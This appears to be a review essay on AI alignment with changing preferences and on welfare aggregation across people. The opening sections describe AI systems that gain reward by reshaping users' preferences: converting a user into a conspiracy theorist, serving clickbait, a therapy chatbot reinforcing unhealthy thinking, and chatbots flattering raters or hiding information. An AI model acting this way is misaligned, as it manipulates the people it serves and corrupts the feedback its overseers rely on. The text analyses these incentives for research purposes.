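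Living with a choice can change what a person values as well as what she knows. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, particularly when their original preference was weak. A buyer who is happy with her television a year later may have bought a good one or grown fond of a mediocre one. A simulated outcome largely avoids this problem, because the evaluator learns what would happen without living through it and judges it by the values she already has.

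In the version of the simulation that Liang and colleagues used most, the evaluator still learned only about the product the customer had bought. In one failure they report, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the chatbot recommended one for $950 as the only suitable model, although another cost $770. The customer's purchase met her requirement, so she had no reason to complain. A fuller version of the simulation also shows the evaluator the rejected options, and it brought ratings and true utility closer together. Outside a simulation, people seldom get that information. The walker who took the holiday, for example, will never know how the cello lessons would have gone.

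### When the system changes the judge

Liang and colleagues assume that a person's underlying preferences stay the same. If they don't, a system can earn a good later rating by changing them.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order a burger. If the assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, it may get more reward by soothing her worries about her health than by helping her keep her resolution. Alice would end up truly content, although this outcome would have horrified her when she made her original request.

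The model is a dynamic reward Markov decision process. It represents the world with a state s and the person with a cognitive state θ, which includes everything that affects how she evaluates an action. Each θ has its own reward function. At every step, the system's action can affect both the next s and the next θ.

A reward function in this model can also score actions taken while the person is in a different cognitive state. Someone who is sober can object to what she would happily do when drunk. Adding θ to the state, as in state augmentation, records which cognitive state she is in, but the designer still has to decide which cognitive state's reward function should score each step.

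In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he goes back to normal if the system stops. His scores for each step are:

| Action | Bob in his natural state | Bob as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system adds up the scores Bob gives at the time. Doing nothing earns 10 per step. Showing him the material earns −100 the first time and 100 each time after that, because he then already likes it. Over two steps, doing nothing totals 20 and showing him the material totals 0. Over three steps the totals are 30 and 100, and over ten they are 100 and 800. From three steps onwards, the system does best by converting Bob and keeping him converted.

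Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems have a similar objective when developers train them to maximise clicks over a long period, since each click reflects what the user likes at that moment. The theoretical incentive doesn't show how much real recommenders change people. But Kanwal and Tran cite a Facebook experiment on 689,003 people in which altering their feeds changed the emotions they expressed. They also cite a randomised study before the 2018 US election in which giving up Facebook reduced political polarisation and increased reported well-being. The second result is a further reason to doubt that clicks are a good measure of welfare.

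Carroll and colleagues also describe a less alarming example than conspiracy theories, in which a robot and a person cook soup together in a computer game. At first the person enjoys only delivering finished soups, but they enjoy each task more with practice. Every soup requires three onions, so someone who enjoys handling onions has more chances to enjoy the game. A robot that maximises the person's enjoyment as it occurs can gain by blocking the plates until the person gives up and starts on the onions. If it maximises their original preferences instead, it can gain by keeping them away from the onions, in case they come to enjoy handling them.

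### The reluctant poet

Using Bob's original preferences would protect him from conversion, but the same rule gives a troubling result in an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. He isn't writing, but an AI assistant could motivate him to start. If he becomes a poet, he will dislike the life and score each step of it −10.

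Suppose that before Derek starts writing poetry, he scores each month as a poet at +10, but once he is a poet, he scores each month at −10. He scores a month without poetry at 0 in both cases, and he needs a month to get started. Over eleven months, encouraging him is worth 100 by his original preferences and −100 by the scores he gives at the time. An assistant that follows his original preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes. One that adds up his scores at the time will not encourage him.

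Judging by scores at the time gives the worse result for Bob but the better one for Derek. Judging by original preferences protects Bob, but in Derek's case it supports changing him into someone who wishes the assistant had never started.

Derek said he wanted to write whether or not it made him happy, and some people will take that as a reason for the assistant to encourage him. But it is hard to defend encouraging him indefinitely, because after ten months of unhappiness he has learned something about a poet's life that he didn't know when he formed the ambition. Pettigrew's weighted average doesn't decide the matter either, because with equal weights the 10 and the −10 cancel.

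Judging everything by his final preferences gives the strangest result. If his ambition returns when he stops writing, the best plan is to keep him writing until the last month and stop encouraging him just before the evaluation. The ambitious Derek then looks back on ten months of poetry and gives them 100, although he hated every month at the time.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which preferences a system should serve. "Doing nothing" means a baseline in which the system takes no action.

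| Objective | What the system maximises | Motive | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The sum of the scores the person gives at each step | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | Rewards making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | The sum of the scores her final preferences give to every step | People judge best in retrospect | Ignores all earlier objections to being changed |
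| Initial reward | The sum of the scores her first preferences give to every step | Later preferences don't count, so changing them should bring no gain | Can lock in her first preferences, or change her as a side effect of serving them |
| Natural shifts reward | The sum of the scores from the preferences she would have had at each step if the system had done nothing | Allows for ordinary growth | Can still change her, and gives no credit for helping her grow further |
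| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only plans that leave her preferences to develop as they would have anyway | Rules out influence | May permit little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The score for the present step alone | A system that ignores the future can't plan to exploit it | Can still influence her, and plans badly |
| Privileged reward | The sum of the scores from one chosen set of preferences | Some preferences are better informed or wiser | Somebody has to choose them, and serving them can still change her |
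| Unanimous improvement | No single total: the plan must be at least as good as doing nothing by every reward function she could come to have, with no further gain possible for one without a loss for another | Harms none of her possible selves | Doing nothing may be the only plan that qualifies |

Several of these objectives resemble existing methods, though Carroll and colleagues stress that the matches depend on simplifying assumptions. They compare ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback with the final-reward objective, because people rate an answer after reading it. A chatbot can then earn higher ratings by flattering the rater, sounding authoritative or hiding information. These tactics mostly affect what the rater believes or how she feels. Simulated outcomes can correct a false belief, such as one about a television, but they offer less protection if the system has changed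 what she wants.

A reward model that developers train once and then optimise over long conversations is closer to the initial-reward objective. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns a client's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then keeps encouraging those patterns. Updating the model regularly might not help. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns his preferences, it will keep showing him the material, and he will ask for more each time the developers check what he wants.

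The rules recommend different treatment for Bob and Derek when the system plans over many steps:

| Objective | Bob, starting in his natural state | Derek, starting with his ambition |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Convert him | Leave him alone |
| Final reward | Convert him | Encourage him until the last step |
| Initial reward | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
| Natural shifts reward | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
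| Constrained real-time reward | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Myopic reward | Leave him alone | Encouragement is optimal |
| Privileged reward | Depends on the chosen preferences | Depends on the chosen preferences |
| Unanimous improvement | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

Apart from privileged reward, only the constrained objective and unanimous improvement leave both men alone. This counts only slightly in their favour, because they seldom recommend anything else. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa when an AI personal trainer could nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once she has some energy she is glad of them and wants them even when she is tired. Her scores are the same as Bob's, with nudges in place of conspiracy theories, so both rules recommend that the trainer not nudge her.

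Any general rule that uses only the scores and how they change must treat Diana and Bob alike, so no such rule can have the trainer nudge Diana and the system leave Bob alone. The obvious difference between the two cases is that conspiracy theories give Bob false beliefs, while exercise doesn't deceive Diana. A designer could add this fact to the description of the state, but nobody could list every such fact in advance for a system that recommends hobbies, politics and holidays to millions of people.

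Unanimous improvement can also fail in the opposite way, by allowing a change that makes someone feel worse. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so an AI system can get him to drink two by making him anxious enough to aim for three. The score he gives his days then falls from −1 to −5, because he is anxious and still missing his target. Yet Carroll and colleagues list this influence as optimal under unanimous improvement.

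The rule approves the plan because it compares drinking two units with drinking one under each reward function. Two units are exactly what the man originally wanted, and by his anxious preferences they are at least better than one. No reward function compares being anxious with being calm, so the anxiety never counts against the plan. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no direct way to express preferences about changes in one's own reward function. The man could object that he doesn't want to become anxious about water, and a system that serves him ought to be able to take that into account.

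### Adding scores from different selves

All eight objectives rely on sums over steps. Carroll and colleagues accept this assumption but note that philosophers dispute it as an account of well-being. Bob's real-time total is therefore additive even though his standards change. A different Bob might judge a year by its best day under either set of standards, and the designer would then have to handle both the change in standards and a judgement that isn't a sum. Recording the full history in the state would let an ordinary reward express whatever the designer decided, but it wouldn't help the designer decide.

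Real-time reward also assumes that 100 points from Bob the conspiracy theorist are worth as much as 100 from Bob in his natural state. A defender of this objective can say that Bob's natural self should have given conversion a lower score if it is really so bad, but a lower score only delays the point at which converting him yields more total reward than leaving him alone. If he gives it −1,000, that point moves from the third step to the thirteenth. To prevent conversion over a longer period, he would have to lower the score again, and the conspiracy theorist could respond by raising his. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting, since each self would be choosing numbers to win instead of reporting how much he cares.

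Their model also takes a broad view of what counts as a change in a person's reward function. They define the reward function as whatever a good learning method would infer from the person at the time, so a man who wants breakfast at eight and refuses a second one at nine has a different reward function. They think it would be better to treat hunger and changes of belief separately, but doubt that current methods can do this reliably. If a system confuses satiation with a change of values, rules against influencing those values could stop it from serving breakfast.

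### Shorter and longer horizons

A developer might try to prevent influence by limiting how far ahead the system plans. Bob is safe from a system that maximises his real-time scores over one or two steps, because conversion takes longer than that to produce a net gain in those scores. This limit also rules out any kind of influence that needs more time.

Discounting has a similar effect. If the system plans for ever but multiplies each later score by γ, it gains by converting Bob only when γ is above 0.55. A γ of 0.55 is a very steep discount for a system meant to give useful long-term advice, because a benefit ten steps away would count for only about a quarter of 1 per cent of its value.

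Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result about real-time reward, for cases in which everything is predictable and a change of preferences is permanent. If the system can reach a higher average score per step after the change than the best average without it, then causing the change will always give a higher total score over a long enough horizon. Any score lost in persuading the person is lost only once, while the gain continues until the horizon ends.

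But a short horizon can encourage other kinds of influence. Suppose a misleading headline is worth 3 to a reader today and an accurate one is worth 2, but a reader who has been misled gets nothing from the site tomorrow. A system that plans for one day will choose the misleading headline. A system that plans for two days will show the accurate one today and the misleading one tomorrow, for a total of 5 instead of 3. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding such clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

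Even the two-day system chooses the misleading headline on the second day, because it counts nothing after that. It avoids clickbait altogether only if it makes a new two-day plan every morning and so never reaches the last day of a plan. Two systems with the same stated horizon can therefore behave differently, depending on whether the horizon marks the end of the task or moves forward each day.

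The incentive to influence people can also appear and then disappear as the horizon lengthens. In one of Carroll and colleagues' artificial examples, changing a person's preferences scores −10 on each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, while doing nothing scores 1 on every step. Changing the preferences gives the higher total only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A developer would therefore create the incentive by lengthening the horizon from 5 steps to 10, and remove it by lengthening the horizon from 10 steps to 20.

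A real system can influence people in many ways, and each may increase its reward over a different range of horizons. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a recommender with a longer horizon might stop using clickbait but start encouraging addictive habits. The choice of objective can also make the horizon irrelevant. Under final reward, converting Bob earns more than doing nothing even over a single step, because his new self gives the conversion 100, while his old self would have given doing nothing 10.

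### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran criticise unanimous improvement because doing nothing always satisfies it, so they expect it to recommend inaction in many real situations. Carroll and colleagues accept that their rule is conservative, and suggest that when doing nothing is the only plan that qualifies, developers should consider whether to build the system at all. That advice is reasonable for a system that recommends conspiracy theories, but it would also count against a personal trainer or a teacher whose pupils don't yet want to learn.

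Kanwal and Tran instead propose that a system should aim at a person's well-being over her whole history, subject to limits on how it may change her. They don't require well-being to be a sum. Their five limits are:

- The system should not create too much conflict between her immediate wants, her practical goals, her longer-term commitments and her values.
- By her final preferences, she should have little reason to wish that things had gone differently.
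- Her preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would have been under some baseline.
- Factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences should not be expected to grow.
- When the system is unsure what she wants, it should preserve her options.

These limits can give different results for Bob and Diana. Converting Bob gives him false beliefs, so it breaks the limit on factual errors however pleased he is afterwards. Nudging Diana doesn't mislead her, and she endorses it later, so whether it is allowed depends mainly on how much influence the third limit permits. The endorsement test would probably protect Derek, since the unhappy poet would want a different history. But if it were the only test, Bob's conversion would pass, and Derek's misery could pass too if the system restored his ambition just before the evaluation.

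Kanwal and Tran's proposal is a sketch without experiments, and it leaves the tolerances and most of the measurements open. The limit on influence depends heavily on these choices. At each step, it caps the distance between the person's expected preferences with the system and those under the baseline, and it also requires the sum of these distances over all steps to stay within a budget.

Suppose a woman's opinion is a number from −1 to 1 and would stay at 0 under the baseline. A system that pushed it to −1 or 1 with equal probability would use none of the budget, because her expected opinion would still be 0. Comparing the full range of possible opinions, instead of their averages, would correct this.

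The sum over time causes a different problem. A lasting change of 0.1 uses 10 units of the budget over 100 steps, while a change of 1 that disappears after five steps uses only 5. By this measure, a slight but permanent fondness for music is a greater influence than a brief period of fanaticism. The cap on each step could rule out the fanaticism, but the fondness for music would still use just as much of the budget. Over a long enough period, any permanent change will exceed a fixed budget, including the changes people hope for from education and therapy.

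The choice of baseline can allow such changes. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education, the right baseline may be a human tutor instead of no intervention. An AI tutor that gave a pupil a lifelong interest in mathematics would then use little of the budget if a good human tutor would have done the same. But somebody has to choose the human tutor for the comparison, and a school that wanted obedient pupils would choose a different one from a school that wanted curious pupils.

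## Adding up welfare across people

A household robot has to plan for everyone in the house. Its usual objective adds up each person's rewards over time, then takes a weighted sum of those totals across people. The best-known argument for adding across people, in Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), does not depend on adding over time.

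### Harsanyi's theorem

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the argument with very little mathematics. It assumes that each person's ranking of gambles meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and that the ranking of gambles as better or worse overall meets them too. A further premise, ex-ante Pareto, connects the two. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. The overall value of an outcome must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, with positive weights:

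W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

To see why, suppose Ann and Ben will each have either a good year or a dull one, and two dull years score 0. In one gamble, a coin toss decides whether both have good years or both have dull ones. In another, it decides which of them has the good year while the other has the dull one. Each person has an even chance of a good year in both gambles, so by the Pareto premise the gambles are equally good:

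½W(both good) = ½W(only Ann's good) + ½W(only Ben's good)

The value of two good years is therefore the sum of their separate values. When only Ann's year varies, the Pareto premise requires the overall ranking to match hers, so her year contributes her utility times a fixed weight.

The proof treats a year as a whole, so Ann may judge hers by its best hour, by its ending or by whether her struggles paid off. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) extends the theorem to machines that act for several people, and defines each person's utility over whole sequences of states without assuming that it is additive over time. Non-additive preferences over histories therefore do not prevent us from summing utility across people. Dread that depends on beliefs does, because it violates independence, and so does an inability to compare two options, because it violates completeness.

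Someone who cares about equality may object to the coin tosses, since the first always leaves Ann and Ben equal and the second never does. She can reject the Pareto premise for gambles but keep it for certain outcomes. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that several philosophers have defended this position. Slightly relaxing the premise makes little difference. In *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, Nascimento (2025) proves that if the Pareto conditions fail by at most a small amount ε, the group's utility is within ε/2 of a weighted sum.

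### Unanimous preferences and pooled moments

Even the weaker premise, about certain outcomes, can conflict with pooling everyone's moments and adding them up. Suppose Ann and Ben each care only about their own best moment, and a machine must choose between two policies.

| | Policy P | Policy Q |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's two moments | 4, 0 | 3, 3 |
| Ben's two moments | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |
| All moments added | 8 | 12 |
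| Best moments added | 8 | 6 |

The pooled sum favours Q by 12 to 8, but Ann and Ben both prefer P. Giving one person more weight doesn't change the result, because Q gives each of them the larger sum of moments. Rescaling the readings helps only in some cases. If the machine cubes each reading before adding, P wins by 128 to 108. But if Q offered 3.9 at every moment, it would win by about 237 to 128, although both people would still prefer P. The machine's designer has to choose between respecting what everyone prefers and counting every moment.

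Harsanyi defended unanimity on the grounds that the overall good depends only on what is good for individuals, not on what he called "the separate interests of a superindividual state". If the machine chooses Q, it goes against what both Ann and Ben want in order to increase a total that neither of them cares about, and nobody else gains.

A defender of counting moments can agree that only individuals matter. For such a defender, each person's welfare is the sum of her experiences, so Q is better for both Ann and Ben, whatever they prefer. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk follow Broome in stating the Pareto premise in terms of what is good for people, not what they prefer, and the pooled sum satisfies that version. The disagreement is therefore about what makes a single life go well, and it would arise even if Ann were the only person affected.

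That makes it hard to defend the same answer in every case. If two patients both choose a longer, more painful procedure because they neglect duration, respecting their agreement gives each of them more pain because of what is probably a mistake. Ann and Ben may not be making a mistake of this kind. If they have seen all the numbers and still want one splendid afternoon instead of two pleasant ones, we would have to be confident that they are wrong about their own good to override them, and the argument for adding up pleasures doesn't seem strong enough to justify that confidence.

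### Comparing people who judge by different rules

Ann and Ben agreed about P and Q, so nobody had to compare their scales. Suppose Ann still judges by her best moment but Ben judges by his total. A machine must choose one plan for both of them, either (7, 0) or (5, 5), on a scale from 0 to 10. Ann scores the plans 7 and 5, and Ben scores them 7 and 10. The combined score is 14 for the first plan and 15 for the second.

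But Ann's score can never exceed 10, while Ben's can reach 20. If the designer rescales the scores so that each person's best possible history is worth 1, Ann's become 0.7 and 0.5 and Ben's become 0.35 and 0.5. The first plan now wins by 1.05 to 1.00. With a thousand moments, Ben's unscaled score could reach 10,000 while Ann's would still stop at 10, so her score would barely affect the machine's choice. Rescaling prevents this, but it assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake, which may be false.

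Choices among gambles can fix the spacing of each person's utility scale, but they can't show how many of Ann's units equal one of Ben's. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, explains that a utilitarian sum requires comparing differences in utility, such as what Ann gains from a plan and what Ben loses, but not knowing which of them is better off to begin with. He imagines an extended utility function V that would give a person's utility based on their circumstances and psychological characteristics. People know little about V and will make mistakes, particularly about those from very different backgrounds, but he argues that even a mistaken judgement can be meaningful.

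He accepts that some comparisons may be impossible. For example, he might never be able to tell whether admirers of an obscure kind of abstract art really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves. Ann and Ben pose a different problem, because they could feel the same at every moment and still rank their histories differently. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng uses Edgeworth's smallest perceivable increment of happiness to defend comparisons between people. This increment could put Ann's and Ben's moments on one scale, but it would not establish whether a loss of 2 from Ann's best moment matters more than a gain of 3 in Ben's total.

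Health economists use a version of the time trade-off method that gives a state the value 1/n if n years in it are as good as one year in a good state. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that this method assumes that well-being adds up over time. Ann's answers would not fit the method, because no number of mildly pleasant years would be as good for her as one year with a better best moment.

### Equality between moments or between lives

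Harsanyi's sum can also favour people who are worse off, depending on how utility relates to well-being. Amartya Sen objected that the utilities in the theorem represent choices among gambles and need not be proportional to well-being. If utility is the square root of well-being, two people at 5 have a total utility of 4.47, while one at 10 and another at 0 have 3.16, although total well-being is 10 in both cases. Ranking outcomes by total utility is then a form of prioritarianism, the view that a gain matters more when it goes to someone worse off. The same square-root utility would make Ann prefer a guaranteed 5 to an even chance of 10 or 0, so the theorem connects attitudes to inequality with attitudes to risk. Greaves defends Harsanyi against Sen's objection in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark debate on utilitarianism*.

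A designer who wants to give priority to the worse off must also decide whether to compare people's moments or their lives. The table shows the results of applying the square root to each moment and to each life's total. It assumes that both people judge by totals.

| Two people's histories | Plain sum | Priority between moments | Priority between lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both have (4, 4) | 16 | 8.00 | 5.66 |
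| They take turns: (9, 0) and (0, 9) | 18 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| One has everything: (9, 9) and (0, 0) | 18 | 6.00 | 4.24 |

Priority between moments makes taking turns no better than giving one person everything, which is hard to accept. It also overrides people's preferences when nobody else is affected. A woman who judges by totals prefers (9, 0) to (4, 4), but this rule would give her (4, 4).

Priority between lives accounts for the fairness of taking turns, but it can neglect someone who is suffering now. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a painkiller. One patient is in agony after eighty happy years, and another has a headache after a hard life. If the priority for worse lives were strong enough, the patient with the headache would get the dose. Most doctors would rightly give it to the patient in agony. One might compare whole lives when distributing income or opportunities, and compare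 moments when relieving severe pain, but a machine would then need a rule for cases where the two standards conflict.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, build concern about inequality into each moment. Their machine would maximise human power, which is roughly how many possible goals each person could reach. They measure it in bits, so a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit and a choice among four is worth 2. Because they base the measure on probabilities of reaching goals, which can't exceed 1, it avoids "utility monsters", people whose enormous utilities would outweigh everyone else's. The machine's reward at each step is

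−(Σ 2^(−Wᵢ))^η

where Wᵢ is person i's power. It then maximises the discounted sum of these rewards. The formula gives so much weight to people with little power that nothing the machine gives to someone who already has 1 bit can make up for taking away another person's last two-way choice.

An η above 1 also makes the machine avoid large changes in the group's power over time. Heitzig and Potham want it to choose a plan in which two people take turns at having 1 and 2 bits of power over one in which both have 1 bit and then both have 2. With η = 1.1 and no discounting, taking turns scores −1.457 and rising together scores −1.467. But if both people prefer their power to grow, rising together is better for the one who would otherwise start with 2 bits, while the other has 1 bit and then 2 under either plan. The machine would therefore reject a plan that one person prefers and nobody opposes.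 Heitzig and Potham deliberately avoid relying on people's actual preferences, because these change and are hard to identify, but as a result the machine can ignore even an obvious preference.

### Envy and position

Some people care about where they stand relative to others. Russell lists such relative preferences among the unsolved problems of serving many people, along with positional goods, whose value depends on other people having less. The best view in the street is one example, because building another house with the same view would make it less special.

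Envy interferes with the proof of Harsanyi's theorem. If Ann minds being behind Ben, she isn't indifferent between the two coin tosses, since she can fall behind him only in the second. The proof also assumes that any year for Ann can be paired with any year for Ben, but a year in which Ann is better off than Ben can't be paired with one in which he is better off than her. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that some versions of the theorem don't need this assumption, but those versions don't determine a unique set of weights.

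In his slides, Russell proposes giving no weight to preferences based on sadism, pride or envy. Suppose a gift is worth 4 to Ben, but ten envious neighbours each lose 0.5. The gift lowers total welfare by 1 if the envy counts, and raises it by 4 if it doesn't. Ignoring the envy seems right if the neighbours simply dislike Ben's success, but less so if they are poor and his gift lets him outbid them for the only flat near the hospital.

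This proposal is also harder to combine with counting moments, because the neighbours' resentment is unpleasant and there is no obvious reason for a machine that adds up experiences to leave it out. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* distinguishes people's preferences about their own welfare from their judgements about what is best overall, and treats those preferences as the natural subject of Harsanyi's theorem. But a runner's wish to win a race concerns both her own life and other people's positions, so this distinction doesn't settle whether to count it.

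### Systems that serve several people

Developers usually combine people's preferences without addressing these questions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they pool comparisons from many people and train one reward model on them. *Beyond Preferences* cites a finding that this is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an answer a point for each alternative ranked below it. Pooling comparisons this way avoids comparing people's scales but loses information about how strongly each person feels.

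Critch and Russell show that even carefully chosen weights can fail if they stay fixed. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values no cake at 0, half at 20 and all of it at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. If the robot is told to give the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from sharing it equally. No robot that maximises a sum of their values with fixed weights can give both of them an expected 27.

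The robot can do this by multiplying each person's weight by the probability that person assigned to the robot's observations. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the ratio of their weights becomes 9 to 1. Giving Alice everything then scores 27, sharing scores 20 and giving Bob everything scores 3. When people hold the same beliefs, their weights change by the same factor, so Harsanyi's ratio stays fixed.

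The result assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Whatever the colour, the bet produces a total utility of 30, while sharing produces 40. Each prefers the bet because each expects to win, so at least one of them must be badly misjudging the odds. Their agreement is therefore a weaker reason to follow them than Ann and Ben's agreement about P, which doesn't depend on disagreement about the facts. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) gives a practical argument for following Alice and Bob's agreement. Critch worries that people or countries that cannot agree on a shared system will build competing ones. A policy that each side expects to benefit from makes a shared system more attractive.

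Even if Alice and Bob each judge by a sum over time, the robot has to remember how well their predictions have done. If they differ in patience, it also has to keep track of time, as it would for one person whose goals had different discount rates. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) studies an AI agent that maximises the sum of several people's payoffs, each discounted at that person's own rate. Each person's utility is still a discounted sum, so the model can't represent Ann's rule unless the designer adds a record of her best moment to the state.

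*Welfarist Control Design* (2026), on systems that control shared resources, suggests that some social goals need a maximum or a product over time instead of a sum. For these goals, the order of the calculations matters. Adding Ann's and Ben's readings at each moment and then taking the maximum gives 4 for P and 6 for Q. Taking each person's maximum first and then adding gives 8 for P and 6 for Q, which matches what they want. The paper also calls for a richer way to describe groups whose members differ in their time preferences. It warns that standard learning methods may not work for every rule, because some rules can't be calculated one step at a time.

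Other proposals leave the choice of rule to whoever uses them. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) updates a system as a society's values shift, and lets the system's designers use any rule for combining preferences. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that equal weighting, consensus and maximising the welfare of the worst-off person express different moral priorities, and that in high-stakes settings the choice may need public or institutional justification. Even if the public approves the rule, designers must still decide whether each person contributes a verdict on a whole history or a list of moments.

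*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) maximises the sum of people's utilities subject to limits on harm to individuals or groups, and tests the method on real preferences about kidney allocation, food distribution, chatbot answers and trolley problems. It assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features of the outcome. This could represent Ann's preferences if "her best moment" were one of the features, since her utility would then be that feature. If the features were her separate moments, no weights would represent her preferences. A limit on harm would not protect her either, because replacing P with Q lowers her best moment from 4 to 3, but the system would record a gain of 2.
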